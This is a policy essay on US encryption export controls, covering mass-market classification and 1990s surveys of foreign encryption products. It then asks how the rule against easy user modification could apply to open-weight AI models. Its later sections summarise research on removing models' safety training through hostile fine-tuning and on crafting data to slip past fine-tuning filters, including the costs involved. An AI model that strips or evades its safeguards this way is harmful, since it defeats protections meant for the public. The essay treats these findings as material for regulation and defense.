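How much a product gains from mass-market status depends on its type. An ordinary business program that fails the retail condition usually stays in 5D002, but its maker can still export it at once under License Exception ENC (§ 740.17) if it uses standard cryptography and is not on the section's lists of more sensitive items. The maker must then file an annual report, which is no longer required for a finished mass-market program. A toolkit gains more, because if it fails the condition, its maker must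 submit a classification request and wait 30 days before most exports.

BIS excludes digital forensics tools, high-capacity network equipment, and products customized for a government from mass-market treatment, no matter how widely suppliers sell them.

A product's mass-market status can change. The British regulators point out that the maker must reassess a product if it stops being generally available or its cryptography changes. A program could lose the classification if the company withdraws it from public sale and offers it only to approved customers.

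### Requests and reports since 2021

BIS has reduced the paperwork further since 2010. *Mass Market (742.15)*, a BIS chart archived in 2013, shows that makers of mass-market chips, cryptographic libraries and toolkits still had to submit a classification request and wait 30 days. BIS ended company registration in September 2016.

In March 2021, BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) moved mass-market chips and toolkits to self-classification and ended annual reports for most finished products. BIS estimated that 75 percent of the self-classification reports it received covered only mass-market products, and that 80 percent of the products in those reports used standard cryptography. It therefore expected 60 percent fewer reports (0.75 × 0.80).

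BIS's current guidance page on mass-market items has not caught up with this rule. The page still lists chips, components and software development kits among the mass-market items that need a formal request, and mentions an annual report for self-classified items without noting that most finished products are now exempt. The regulation itself limits the request for chips and toolkits to those that are *not* mass-market. An exporter should follow the regulation, which sorts products as follows:

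| Product | Can the maker classify it alone? | Filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished mass-market product, standard cryptography | Yes | None |
| Mass-market chip or other component, and its executable software | Yes | Annual report by February 1 |
| Stand-alone mass-market toolkit or development kit | Yes | None |
| Mass-market product with non-standard cryptography | No | Request, with a 30-day wait for most destinations |
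| Chip, library or toolkit that is not mass-market | No | Request, with a 30-day wait for most destinations |

Non-standard cryptography means, broadly, algorithms or protocols that are proprietary and unpublished. Officials have to ask the maker how these work, whereas they can look up a published algorithm. The same reasoning seems to explain why the 2021 rule also ended the requirement to email a notice about public encryption source code, unless the code uses non-standard cryptography.

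Most cryptographic libraries, which are collections of security routines that programmers build into other software, still need a classification request. To avoid one, a component must have a primary function other than security, and a cryptographic library does not. BIS said in 2021 that it expected most libraries and modules to still need a request for this reason. A stand-alone toolkit may not need one, because it can qualify as a finished product and the primary-function condition applies only to components.

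The company submits a request through BIS's online system and answers a technical questionnaire. BIS can stop the 30-day clock while it seeks more information, but the company can still export to a listed group of allied countries without waiting. The encryption coordinator at Fort Meade reviews both the requests and the annual reports. Once BIS has classified a product, the company can patch or rename it freely, but a change to its cryptographic functions requires a new request.

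### Three products with the same algorithm

Three American products might all encrypt messages with a 256-bit key and the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a public algorithm. Someone who intercepted a message from any of them would face 2²⁵⁶ possible keys.

The first example is a messaging app that anyone can buy for three dollars in an app store. Users install it themselves and cannot alter its encryption. The maker classifies it as 5D992.c and files nothing. It can sell the app in most countries the same day, including to an official in a foreign ministry.

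A second company builds a messaging system for the interior ministry of a country outside the allied group. It adapts the software to the ministry's procedures, agrees on the price in a contract and sends engineers to install it. The system is not sold from stock, and the ministry cannot install it without substantial help. BIS would also exclude it from mass-market treatment because it is customized for a government. The software stays in 5D002, and the company needs a license to deliver it to the ministry. The company could sell the same system to a private firm in that country under License Exception ENC 30 days after submitting a classification request, but it would have to report its sales twice a year.

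The third product is a toolkit that software companies use to add encrypted messaging to their own programs. Its maker negotiates terms with each customer, so the toolkit fails the retail condition and stays in 5D002. The maker must submit a request and wait 30 days before exporting it to most countries. After that, License Exception ENC allows sales to governments as well as companies, except in embargoed countries.

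| | Messaging app | Government system | Developer toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm and key | AES, 256 bits | AES, 256 bits | AES, 256 bits |
| Manner of sale | Open sale at a posted price | Contract with one ministry | Negotiated with each customer |
| Entry | 5D992.c | 5D002 | 5D002 |
| Sale to a ministry outside the allied group | Immediate | License | After a 30-day request |

The same toolkit code could be treated differently if its maker offered a compiled version on its website at a fixed price to any developer. It might then qualify as a stand-alone mass-market toolkit and need neither a request nor a report. The maker would still have to argue that the toolkit interests a wide enough public and that an ordinary user can install it. That would be difficult under the British reading of the note, although the 2021 rule presupposes that at least some toolkits qualify.

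The government system is harder to reclassify because the ministry is paying partly for the customization. The license requirement gives the US government a say in whether the ministry gets the tailored software and the engineers' help, but the ministry's staff can still get 256-bit AES by buying the app.

The note's test is whether a member of the public may buy the product, not how many people use it. The app could therefore qualify as soon as it went on sale, before it had any customers, while the ministry's system would fail even if 200,000 officials used it every day. BIS does consider the quantity sold, as one of several factors.

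A product's capability matters less. Since 2002, key length has not affected whether a product meets the note, but BIS still applies other technical limits to products that could serve whole organizations. For example, network infrastructure with keys longer than 80 bits loses mass-market eligibility if it can carry at least 250 megabits of encrypted wide-area traffic per second, or encrypt calls and messages for more than 2,500 endpoints.

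A device can meet every mass-market condition and still contain a chip powerful enough to fall under the newer controls on advanced computing chips, which are unrelated to encryption. The copy of the control list in *Classification Details* puts such devices in a separate paragraph, 5A992.z, and lists both regional stability and anti-terrorism as reasons for control. The computing performance of these devices can bring back a license requirement that retail sale had removed.

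## The evidence that strong encryption was already available abroad

Throughout the 1990s, American software companies argued that export controls on encryption were pointless because foreigners could buy it elsewhere. They supported the claim with lists of foreign products, which grew from 264 entries in 1993 to 805 in 1999. By 1996 the government accepted that many such products existed, but officials still questioned their quality and how many people used them. President Clinton had also decided that the existence of these products would not settle export cases.

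### The industry's lists

In May 1993 the Software Publishers Association commissioned the first systematic list of encryption products available abroad. Stephen Walker presented the results to a House subcommittee that October (*Testimony by Stephen T. Walker*, 1993). He spoke for the association and was also president of Trusted Information Systems, a security company whose encryption products were subject to the export controls.

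The researchers gathered product literature, trade articles and replies to requests they posted on the internet. At least two of them read each brochure, and they telephoned vendors about unclear technical details. They counted products that encrypted text, files or data, but not voice or fax products. By October 12 they had found 264 foreign products from 21 countries, 86 of them British. They found that 123 of the 264 used 56-bit DES, which American companies could generally export only to banks and to subsidiaries of US firms.

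The team also ordered a few file-encryption programs from suppliers in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Israel and Russia, and received them within days. Walker called them first-rate. But the buyer was American, and a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA later noted that some governments might allow DES exports to the United States because DES was a US standard. The purchases were therefore weaker evidence of what a buyer in Libya could get.

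An administration representative had already told a federal advisory board in July 1993 that the government needed to know how foreign products affected the market, not just that they existed. Walker suspected that officials would keep asking for more detail to delay. The association still kept counting, and *EPIC Files Suit* (1995), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, put the total at over 450 products from 27 countries, 179 of them using DES.

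### The Commerce and NSA study

In late 1994 the President's national security advisor ordered a study of the international market for encryption. Commerce and the NSA finished it in July 1995 and released a censored version in January 1996. Reinsch (1996), the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, explained the method to a Senate committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Commerce asked staff at 31 US embassies about local demand and the American share of sales, and sent a questionnaire to software companies. The NSA bought foreign programs and had its codebreakers examine them.

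Banisar (1996), in *EPIC*, reproduced the study's declassified summary. The NSA acquired 28 programs from 22 producers in ten countries, and 21 of the programs supposedly used DES. Commerce disclosed in its press release that some of the programs were less secure than advertised. The government deleted a secret passage that immediately followed the product counts, and the published summary does not give the number of weak programs.

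The study found two markets. American companies made about 75 percent of the word processors, spreadsheets and other general-purpose programs on sale abroad, including every one Commerce found that had encryption. Foreign companies competed in specialized security software, mostly in their home markets. Customers usually bought those programs directly from the manufacturer, because shops did not stock them. Foreign encryption software was therefore available, but much of it was not sold at retail, which US rules later made the test for American products.

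Evidence of lost sales was thin. Embassy sources in 14 countries thought US controls limited the American market share, while sources in seven saw little or no effect. Commerce sent its questionnaire to 206 companies and other interested parties, and 36 encryption producers completed it. Only one could give specific examples of a foreign competitor winning a sale after the US government had denied a license. That number probably understates the losses, because only seven of the respondents used the State Department's licensing system. Many of the others avoided it by selling weaker products abroad or not exporting.

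### The National Research Council's assessment

Congress asked for an independent study in November 1993, and the National Research Council published it in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The 16-member committee that wrote it included a retired NSA official, a former attorney general and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. Thirteen members had security clearances.

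The National Research Council committee examined the list that Trusted Information Systems was still compiling, which by March 1996 had reached 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones. The company had brochures for all the products but physical copies of fewer than 10 percent. The committee found serious flaws just by reading the brochures and manuals. One British program accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli product let users set the minimum key length to zero.

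A Danish product shows how little the name of an algorithm guaranteed. It used DES, but made the key from eight typed characters, and the committee expected many users to type letters of only one case:

- eight letters of one case: 26⁸, or about 209 billion keys
- a 40-bit key: 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion keys

For those users, a product sold as 56-bit encryption had about a fifth as many possible keys as the 40-bit programs that American companies could already export. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average, so its criticism applied to counting products by their labels, wherever they were made.

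The committee thought both sides were partly right about whether the controls worked. Major powers made their own encryption, which US controls could not affect, and anyone with modest technical skill could download a program from the internet. But a separate security program takes effort to use, so most people do not bother. Encryption built into an ordinary email program or word processor protects people without that effort, and few foreign companies sold such products. The government had slowed the use of encryption by restricting American products, though the committee could not say by how much. Few people in the United States encrypted anything either, even though the law let them use any encryption they wanted.

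The committee expected widespread use of encryption in the long run, because export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. According to Tech Monitor, it recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export and raising that threshold periodically. It did not recommend abolishing the controls.

### The 1999 survey and a later check

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the industry list in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (June 1999), three months before the White House announced its new policy. They worked at George Washington University and at the research division of Network Associates, a security software company. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the controls, paid part of the study's cost.

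In three weeks of searching the web, trade publications and mailing lists, they found 149 products that were not on the December 1997 list.

| Date | Foreign products | Producing countries | Algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 123 with DES |
| December 1995 | Over 450 | 27 | 179 with DES |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | At least 167 with algorithms stronger than DES |

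The 167 products with stronger algorithms were about a fifth of the total. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, based on programs that the Network Associates laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years. They did not describe how the laboratory had tested them. Like the earlier lists, theirs counted each program once, regardless of how many people used it.

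The survey profiled nine foreign competitors, some of which clearly had customers. Check Point, an Israeli company, reported that more than 17,000 networks used its product to encrypt traffic between sites. The survey also included evidence of foreign expertise, which is harder to fake than marketing claims. When the US government invited designs for a successor to DES, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad.

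In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar counted 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, but the 1999 list had been accumulating entries since 1993, so the two figures do not show a decline. The survey confirms that foreign supply was broad and lasting. It cannot show what would have happened under continued controls, because the United States had relaxed them 16 years earlier.

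### Why the surveys did not force a decision

The surveys gave good evidence that buyers could in fact get encryption products from sources outside the United States, which was half of the formal foreign-availability test. They gave little evidence of sufficient quantity, because nobody had counted copies or users, and the evidence on comparable quality conflicted. Walker told Congress that Commerce required only proof that foreign products existed, but the test also required sufficient quantity and comparable quality.

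Before 1996, the foreign-availability procedure did not apply to most encryption. The State Department could consider foreign availability when it licensed items on the munitions list, but it did not have to, and no court could review its decision. Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* reports that the exceptions that moved certain encryption products to Commerce had no foreign-availability test either. For items on the Commerce list, the law required officials to consider substantially equivalent foreign products, and companies could challenge licensing decisions before a judge. Moving encryption to Commerce would therefore have given exporters a legal use for their surveys of foreign products.

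Executive Order 13026, in which President Clinton announced the transfer of encryption products to Commerce Department control, also made the foreign-availability provisions of the Export Administration Act inapplicable to those products. In a passage reprinted in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), Clinton determined that exporting them could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products when deciding whether to license or decontrol an export, but did not have to act on them.

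Clinton's second reason was that the government could not discuss the facts about foreign products in public or in court without exposing classified information. This is plausible for individual products. If officials ruled that a German program was not comparable to an American one, its users would learn that the NSA could probably read their messages. A few months earlier, the National Research Council's members with security clearances had concluded that the public could reasonably debate the general direction of encryption policy without classified material, but they accepted that such material mattered in specific cases. Under Clinton's approach, nobody outside the government could check its judgment about any foreign product.

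The January 2000 rule was therefore a policy choice that the government made without a formal finding of foreign availability. In its report a year later, the Bureau of Export Administration said the remaining controls could be "very effective", because a core group of industry leaders supplied much of the world's cryptography. It added that the countries learning to make sophisticated products were mostly friendly. The bureau had to justify the controls to keep them, so its opinion is not independent evidence that they worked, but the report does show that the government had not officially accepted the industry's argument.

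### Competing explanations for the change

Industry's claim that the controls were futile depended on whether people the United States wanted to monitor could get good encryption elsewhere. The most capable governments could, whatever American companies did, but for everyone else it depended on whether they would find a specialized product, pay for it and use it correctly.

The commercial argument needed less proof, because a company can lose a sale to a bad foreign product if the customer cannot tell that it is bad. The Commerce and NSA study found that this happened. Walker described one company that lost a $400,000 order because the United States would not let it export the DES version of a product that a foreign government had chosen as a standard. A large computer company lost two European sales worth about $80 million because of encryption that was a small part of the system.

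Some foreign companies built their marketing on the restrictions. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. In a 1998 report, a federal advisory committee credited Brokat with half of the European internet banking market, although encryption brought in at most 10 percent of its revenue. The committee also complained that foreign competitors were telling customers that all American products had a back door for the US government. The damage to American companies came partly from Washington's promotion of key recovery, and it could occur even if foreign products were no better.

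Companies also worried about differences between countries' regulations. In the January 2000 notice, included in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Public Comments on Encryption Rule* (2000), the bureau promised to protect US exporters from any disadvantage if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. The bureau kept that promise in October.

A third argument, which did not depend on whether encryption was available abroad, was that it protects Americans. The National Research Council's committee cited industrial espionage, identity theft and attacks on banking and power networks, and concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Export controls weakened security at home even though they did not apply there. Netscape limited the encryption in the browser it offered online because foreigners could download it, and most Americans used that version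 instead of the stronger one sold in shops. Microsoft planned to ship a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 computer.

The administration was also under pressure from the courts and Congress. The lawsuits over source code had created a risk that the licensing system would be ruled unconstitutional, though they mostly concerned publication and did little directly for companies selling finished programs. Several bills would have helped those companies. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the PROTECT Act of 1999, a senator explained that the bill would allow immediate export of strong encryption whenever foreign products had the same strength. Clinton had refused to accept that rule in his order, and the bill would have required it. The Senate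 Commerce Committee approved the bill, but it went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. By changing the rules itself, the administration satisfied much of the industry's demand and kept its discretion.

### What the security agencies objected to and what they kept

Intelligence officials knew that encryption would spread and mainly wanted to delay it. According to the National Research Council, supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant share of the traffic intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted. Each year that popular American software was exported with weak encryption or none, intelligence agencies kept some of their access to foreign communications, even if a determined target could buy stronger encryption from a foreign supplier.

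Law-enforcement officials worried about criminals and terrorists, and hoped key recovery would give investigators lawful access. *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, given for the Justice Department in 1997, opposed lifting the controls "for the sake of uncertain commercial benefits" while a worldwide key-recovery system still seemed possible. Reinsch had told the Senate in 1996 that decontrol by statute would endanger Americans and destroy any hope of consensus. These objections lost force as key recovery failed to catch on, but the concern about investigations remained.

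The export controls had two purposes, according to the National Research Council. They delayed the spread of strong encryption, and they let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. In 2000 the government largely gave up the first purpose for ordinary commercial products. It kept much of the second through sales reports and advance reviews, in which the NSA took part, and it still required licenses for non-retail sales to foreign governments. The Justice Department and the FBI had first joined licensing decisions with the 1996 transfer.

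Between January 14 and the end of September 2000, the bureau processed 680 review requests covering 1,077 items with keys longer than 64 bits. It made 65 percent of those items, or about 700, eligible for export as retail products. Over the fiscal year, it denied only nine of 1,094 license applications. By then, the system blocked very few sales and gave the government a detailed view of the American encryption industry.

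### How much availability explains

Foreign availability helps explain why the controls loosened. Without foreign rivals, American companies would have had fewer sales to lose, and officials could have expected each restriction to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad for longer. Because the commercial argument depended on foreign availability, it is impossible to say exactly how much of the change availability caused.

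Foreign availability explains the timing of the rule changes less well. Walker's team had already bought foreign DES programs in 1993, yet the government did not free most DES exports until the end of 1998. The surveys recorded steady growth, from 656 products to 805 in about a year and a half, while the rules moved from a 56-bit limit for most buyers to no limit for private ones. The counts show no sudden change in foreign supply large enough to account for that shift. The White House announcement came after years of commercial complaints, a court defeat over source code and votes in congressional committees.

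Availability abroad explains very little about the form of the 2000 rule. An exporter seeking retail status did not have to identify any foreign competitors, and a non-retail product still needed a license for most foreign ministries even if several foreign companies offered the same thing. Exports to Iran remained prohibited, although the 1999 survey listed it among the countries that made encryption products. In FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*, a lawyer for technology companies complained that the government had not decontrolled "even widely available encryption technology". The rule makes more sense as a bargain in which companies gained access to foreign markets while the security agencies could still examine the products and have a say over sales to governments.

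## The rule against easy user modification, applied to fine-tunable weights

Under the Cryptography Note, a product qualifies as mass-market only if users cannot easily change its cryptographic functions. A finished app usually meets this condition because few customers can alter compiled code, but many people download open model weights to change them. A literal version of the condition would exclude every open-weight model. Whether a looser version could work depends on the condition's original purpose.

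### What the condition protected

The condition goes back to the 1992 arrangement for 40-bit software. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) lists the State Department's technical requirements, which first appeared in a department newsletter rather than in the regulations. A program could not let the user "or any other program" alter the encryption mechanism, the range of possible keys, or the key management, which is the part of a program that handles the keys. Without the words about other programs, a customer who could not edit the software might still have run a patch that someone else had written.

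The department also used the sample-text test that Commerce later adopted, but the test proved only that the applicant's copy used the approved algorithm. The ban on alteration let officials assume that every buyer would run the program they had tested.

For a similar reason, the department usually released only the object code, the compiled version, when it moved a product to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. The source code had identical functions, but it generally stayed on the munitions list because a programmer could modify it more easily.

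*Notice to exporters 2018/07* gives examples of how British regulators read the word "easily". A product normally passes if users can choose from a preset list of algorithms and key sizes, or turn the encryption on and off, even if doing so is simple. It normally fails if users can edit, add or remove algorithms. It also fails if they can have an outside device, such as a hardware security module, do the encryption.

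The effort needed to modify a product therefore matters less than the rule's wording suggests. Anyone can flip a switch in a second, but a reviewer can examine both settings in advance. If a programmer adds an algorithm, no reviewer will have seen the result, even though the work might take a week.

### Open cryptographic interfaces

A product most clearly fails the condition when it has a place where customers can insert their own encryption. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) calls this an "open cryptographic interface" if customers can use it without the manufacturer's help. An interface limited to a fixed set of algorithms is not open, nor is a general programming interface that has no cryptography of its own. The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) equates products that have an open interface with what the industry called "crypto-with-a-hole".

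In the mid-1990s the government controlled programs with a "socket" for encryption even if they contained no encryption, because the State Department and the NSA regarded them as having a latent cryptographic capability. The National Research Council reports that, as a result, most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program that verifies the identity of network users, removed its encryption code and every call to that code. They presumably removed the calls because these showed where a foreign programmer could attach a replacement.

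As the National Research Council explained, officials worried that if American companies exported many applications with the same interface, a single foreign company could sell a strong encryption module that worked with all of them. That company would not need a popular word processor or email program of its own.

Microsoft got around the problem by making Windows NT run only cryptographic modules that Microsoft had digitally signed. It would sign a module only if the vendor promised to comply with US export rules, and the government still decided case by case whether the vendor could export the module. In June 1995 the State Department released Windows NT, with its cryptographic interface and a 40-bit module, to the Commerce Department's controls. The National Research Council warned that any such scheme depended on users being unable to trivially bypass the signature check and on the signer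 keeping its private key safe. Under the later legal definition, a manufacturer's signature counts as intervention, so this kind of interface is closed.

The government relaxed its rules on open interfaces more slowly than its other encryption rules. From October 2000, companies could export products with open interfaces to any buyer in the European Union and eight other countries, but needed a license to export them elsewhere, except to subsidiaries of US companies for internal use (Federal Register). The rule that extended mass-market treatment to keys of any length left this requirement unchanged (Federal Register, 2002). An older BIS guidance page, *Identifying Encryption Items*, places open-interface items in paragraph (b)(2) of the License Exception ENC rules, and BIS's *Mass market* excludes everything in that paragraph from mass-market treatment.

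### The separate route for source code

Public source code would also fail the condition, but the government lifted controls on it because it was public. Whether users can easily modify encryption code can matter again once someone builds it into a product.

Under the text of License Exception ENC published by BIS, for example, companies can re-export foreign products that contain US encryption code subject to the EAR if BIS has already authorized that code and nobody has changed its cryptographic functions.

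Open weights are more like source code than a boxed program, because people can readily change both weights and source code. Under current law, publication also removes both from the scope of the EAR. A modification condition in a mass-market rule for AI would therefore not affect published weights unless the government first ended the exclusion for published material for powerful models or attached conditions to it. The government would then have to decide which changes count under the modification condition.

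### What users change in a model

Besides fine-tuning, users can change downloaded weights by merging or compressing them. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, to produce a model with some of the abilities of each. Compression stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware, but this slightly changes the model's answers.

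An encryption program has an identifiable part that does the encrypting, so the Cryptography Note can restrict changes to that part and let users change everything else. A language model has no separate part for virology or for refusing dangerous requests. The same weights contribute to answers on many subjects, so a company that fine-tunes a model on legal documents may also alter how it responds to a question about pathogens. A rule for weights would have to specify an effect, such as a new ability or a lost safeguard, instead of a component.

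Developers can make the weights themselves safer in two main ways. They can train a finished model to refuse certain requests, or they can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training may leave the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. Further fine-tuning can then bring those abilities back quickly.

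### How long safeguards last

#### Refusal training

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of refusals. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (individual weights) against nine kinds of tampering. Some were deliberate attempts to remove safeguards, while others imitated ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. For each combination of model and method, the team tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than 10 percent. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

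Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. After the most effective attack, all 21 scored above 0.74, far higher than before tampering, and kept most of their general ability. Other researchers had trained five of them, all versions of the same Llama model, to resist such attacks.

The limit on how much ability a model could lose makes this result more convincing. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, some models complied with harmful requests but had lost too much ability to be of much practical help. Even with the limit, the score measures willingness to answer, and a small model that willingly describes a weapon may still describe it wrongly. The study is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but it does not establish that these 21 models are dangerous without them.

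Earlier research was often more optimistic. Developers of defenses reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps (updates of the weights) of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the defenses, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. One defense, TAR, trained a model against simulated tampering. O'Brien and colleagues report that in later tests it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

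#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried the other approach. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program searched every document for listed terms, and in one version a small AI model then checked the flagged documents for false alarms. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. The two-stage version added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

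The team tested the models with questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering, as a proxy for knowledge that would be dangerous to test directly. A model can get 46 percent right on the standard version of this test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models knew much less about these topics than the unfiltered one but did about as well on unrelated subjects.

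They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this training, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defenses. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

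When given a passage containing the answer, a filtered model could use the passage about as well as an unfiltered model could. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the models, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

These results should be treated with some caution because O'Brien and colleagues tested their own defense, as the developers of the earlier defenses had. They also stopped training once an unfiltered model could answer half of the standard biothreat questions, so their models were weak by current standards. A more capable model might relearn a missing subject from fewer examples, or work it out from related material that the filter left in.

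### Three narrower readings

#### Removing safeguards

A regulator could choose to disqualify only models whose safeguards users can easily remove. *TamperBench* suggests that all 21 models it tested would be disqualified, including small ones that may have little dangerous knowledge to protect.

The reading would also reward the wrong models. A base model, which has finished its main training but has not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests, would pass because it has no refusals to remove. A developer could therefore qualify by leaving out a safeguard that works for most users most of the time. A regulator could prevent this by also requiring safeguards, but would then need a standard for them, and no model in the *TamperBench* study has refusal training that would meet it.

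A further difficulty is that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when the user doesn't intend it. A hospital that adapted a model to its medical notes could, without noticing, make the kind of change the rule was meant to prevent.

#### Changes below a stated cost

The word "easily" suggests a threshold. A rule could count only changes that cost less than a certain amount of money or computation, so that a model passes if nobody can make it dangerous for less. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment gives a sense of the scale:

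- original training: 550 billion tokens
- hostile fine-tuning: 305 million tokens
- ratio: 305 million ÷ 550 billion, or about 1/1,800

The hostile fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. The best published resistance to fine-tuning has therefore been tested against an attack that a student could afford. The models might have withstood a much longer attack, but the experiment gives only a lower bound on the cost of breaking them.

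The 2025 rule on model weights included a compute limit for models derived from published ones, but compute is a poor measure of how much a change matters. A few hundred fine-tuning steps can remove a model's refusals, while a company may use far more compute to teach a model a new language.

A cost threshold based on an ordinary user's budget would also be far too low, because one skilled person can modify a model and post the result for everyone else to download. Foreign encryption modules posed the same problem, since one supplier did the work for every customer. The threshold would have to be based on what the most capable person willing to share the result could spend. It would need regular revision as hardware and methods improved, and raising it would not bring back models that had already passed.

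#### Adding dangerous abilities

Under the reading closest to the rule's original purpose, only changes that give a model a new dangerous ability count. Encryption officials worried that customers would strengthen a 40-bit program. They did not mind if customers switched the encryption off, since that gave nobody a capability the government had not reviewed.

Under this reading, removing refusals would not count as a modification if the reviewer had already tested the model without them. Current encryption rules make a similar distinction for products whose encryption works only after the maker supplies a license key. According to BIS, such a product stays outside the main encryption entry until someone activates the encryption, but only if the activation mechanism is secure. If it isn't, BIS treats the encryption as though it were already available. Refusal training in open weights is insecure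 in the same sense, so a regulator should count the abilities it restricts as part of the model.

The remaining question is whether users can easily add abilities that the model actually lacks. Filtering the training data makes this harder, so a developer that did so would have some evidence that its model meets the rule, but refusal training alone would not count.

Supplied documents are harder to classify. A filtered model that reads a virology paper has not changed, but it can now answer questions it could not answer before. The closest encryption example is a product that hands its work to an outside device, and that product fails the British test. Applying the example strictly would disqualify nearly all models, because nearly all can read a document. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a search tool limits how much the model adds, because a person could use the same tool directly. That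 is persuasive for facts that are easy to find and understand, but less so for a model that can combine several technical papers into a plan, an ability their multiple-choice questions did not test.

### Fine-tuning through an API

When a provider offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer sends training examples through an API, the provider trains a modified copy on its own servers, and the customer uses that copy without receiving its weights. The provider can inspect the examples before training and test the copy afterward.

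This arrangement resembles a closed cryptographic interface, in which a customer's proposed change takes effect only if the manufacturer intervenes. Hossain and colleagues point out that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning require central control of the process, so they are mainly useful to commercial providers. Someone working with downloaded weights can leave these defenses out.

A fine-tuning provider has a harder job than Microsoft had. Microsoft's signature identified a fixed piece of code, and Microsoft relied on the vendor's promise to obey the law. The fine-tuning provider has to predict how a set of examples will affect a model's behavior. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which users prepared training data that avoided the provider's filters but still produced a harmful model. The provider therefore has to test the modified model as well as check the data, and no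 set of tests can cover everything customers might ask it.

If a provider discovers that a customized model gives dangerous answers, it can still withdraw the model and examine records of how the customer used it.

The October 2000 encryption rule suggests how a government might supervise such a service without reviewing every customized model. It let companies export products that enabled foreign software to work with American encryption, for example by signing the software. The government did not review the foreign software, but it required limited reports from the exporter (Federal Register). A fine-tuning provider could similarly check each change itself and report certain kinds of changes to the government.

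The encryption rules also offer a guide to when a modified model should need a new review. Makers can patch a classified product without a new classification, but they need one if its cryptographic functions change. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they also need one if a change in another technical characteristic, such as the speed of encryption, affects the product's eligibility. A provider could likewise fine-tune a model for tone, format or company vocabulary without a new review, and request one if tests revealed a dangerous ability that the original model lacked. The provider would be judging its own product, as makers of mass-market encryption already do. If it let customers download the modified weights, it could no longer supervise further changes.

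### Reviewing what users can make

The rule against easy user modification can apply almost unchanged to fine-tuning on a provider's servers, where it would mean that the provider checks each change and can reverse it. For open weights, a government would have to drop the rule as a condition of eligibility, because a literal version excludes every model, a version based on safeguards favors models that have none, and a version based on cost depends on a threshold that nobody knows how to set.

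The condition's purpose is easier to keep. Encryption officials limited what users could change so that people would use the same product the officials had reviewed. With open weights, a reviewer could instead test the versions that users are likely to make. Specialists would remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on relevant technical material and give it documents and search tools. The government would then classify the model by the most dangerous version they produced within a stated budget. OpenAI similarly fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to look for worst-case abilities before releasing their weights in 2025.

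Such a review would still need a budget, but for a different purpose. Under the cost reading, any change that falls below the budget disqualifies a model, so even a harmless change could be enough if it is cheap. In a worst-case review, the budget determines how hard the testers try. The result depends on what the modified model can do, so a weak model would pass even if anyone could strip its refusals in minutes.

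The result would also be less durable than an encryption classification. The maker of an encryption product controls later changes to it and knows when to ask for a new review. Anyone can modify open weights, and someone who finds a better method a year after release may have no reason to tell the government. Because the government could not recall copies people had already downloaded, a cautious reviewer would test with far more than the $136 of computing in the *Deep Ignorance* example and leave a margin for later improvements in method.

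## The primary-function exclusion, applied to general-purpose models

The encryption rules classify products partly by what they are for. Since June 2010, this test has kept most appliances, games and industrial machines out of the encryption category, however strong their encryption. A worst-case review of an AI model would instead classify it by the most dangerous thing people can make it do. A purpose test for AI would appeal to developers, because few build general-purpose models to attack computer networks.

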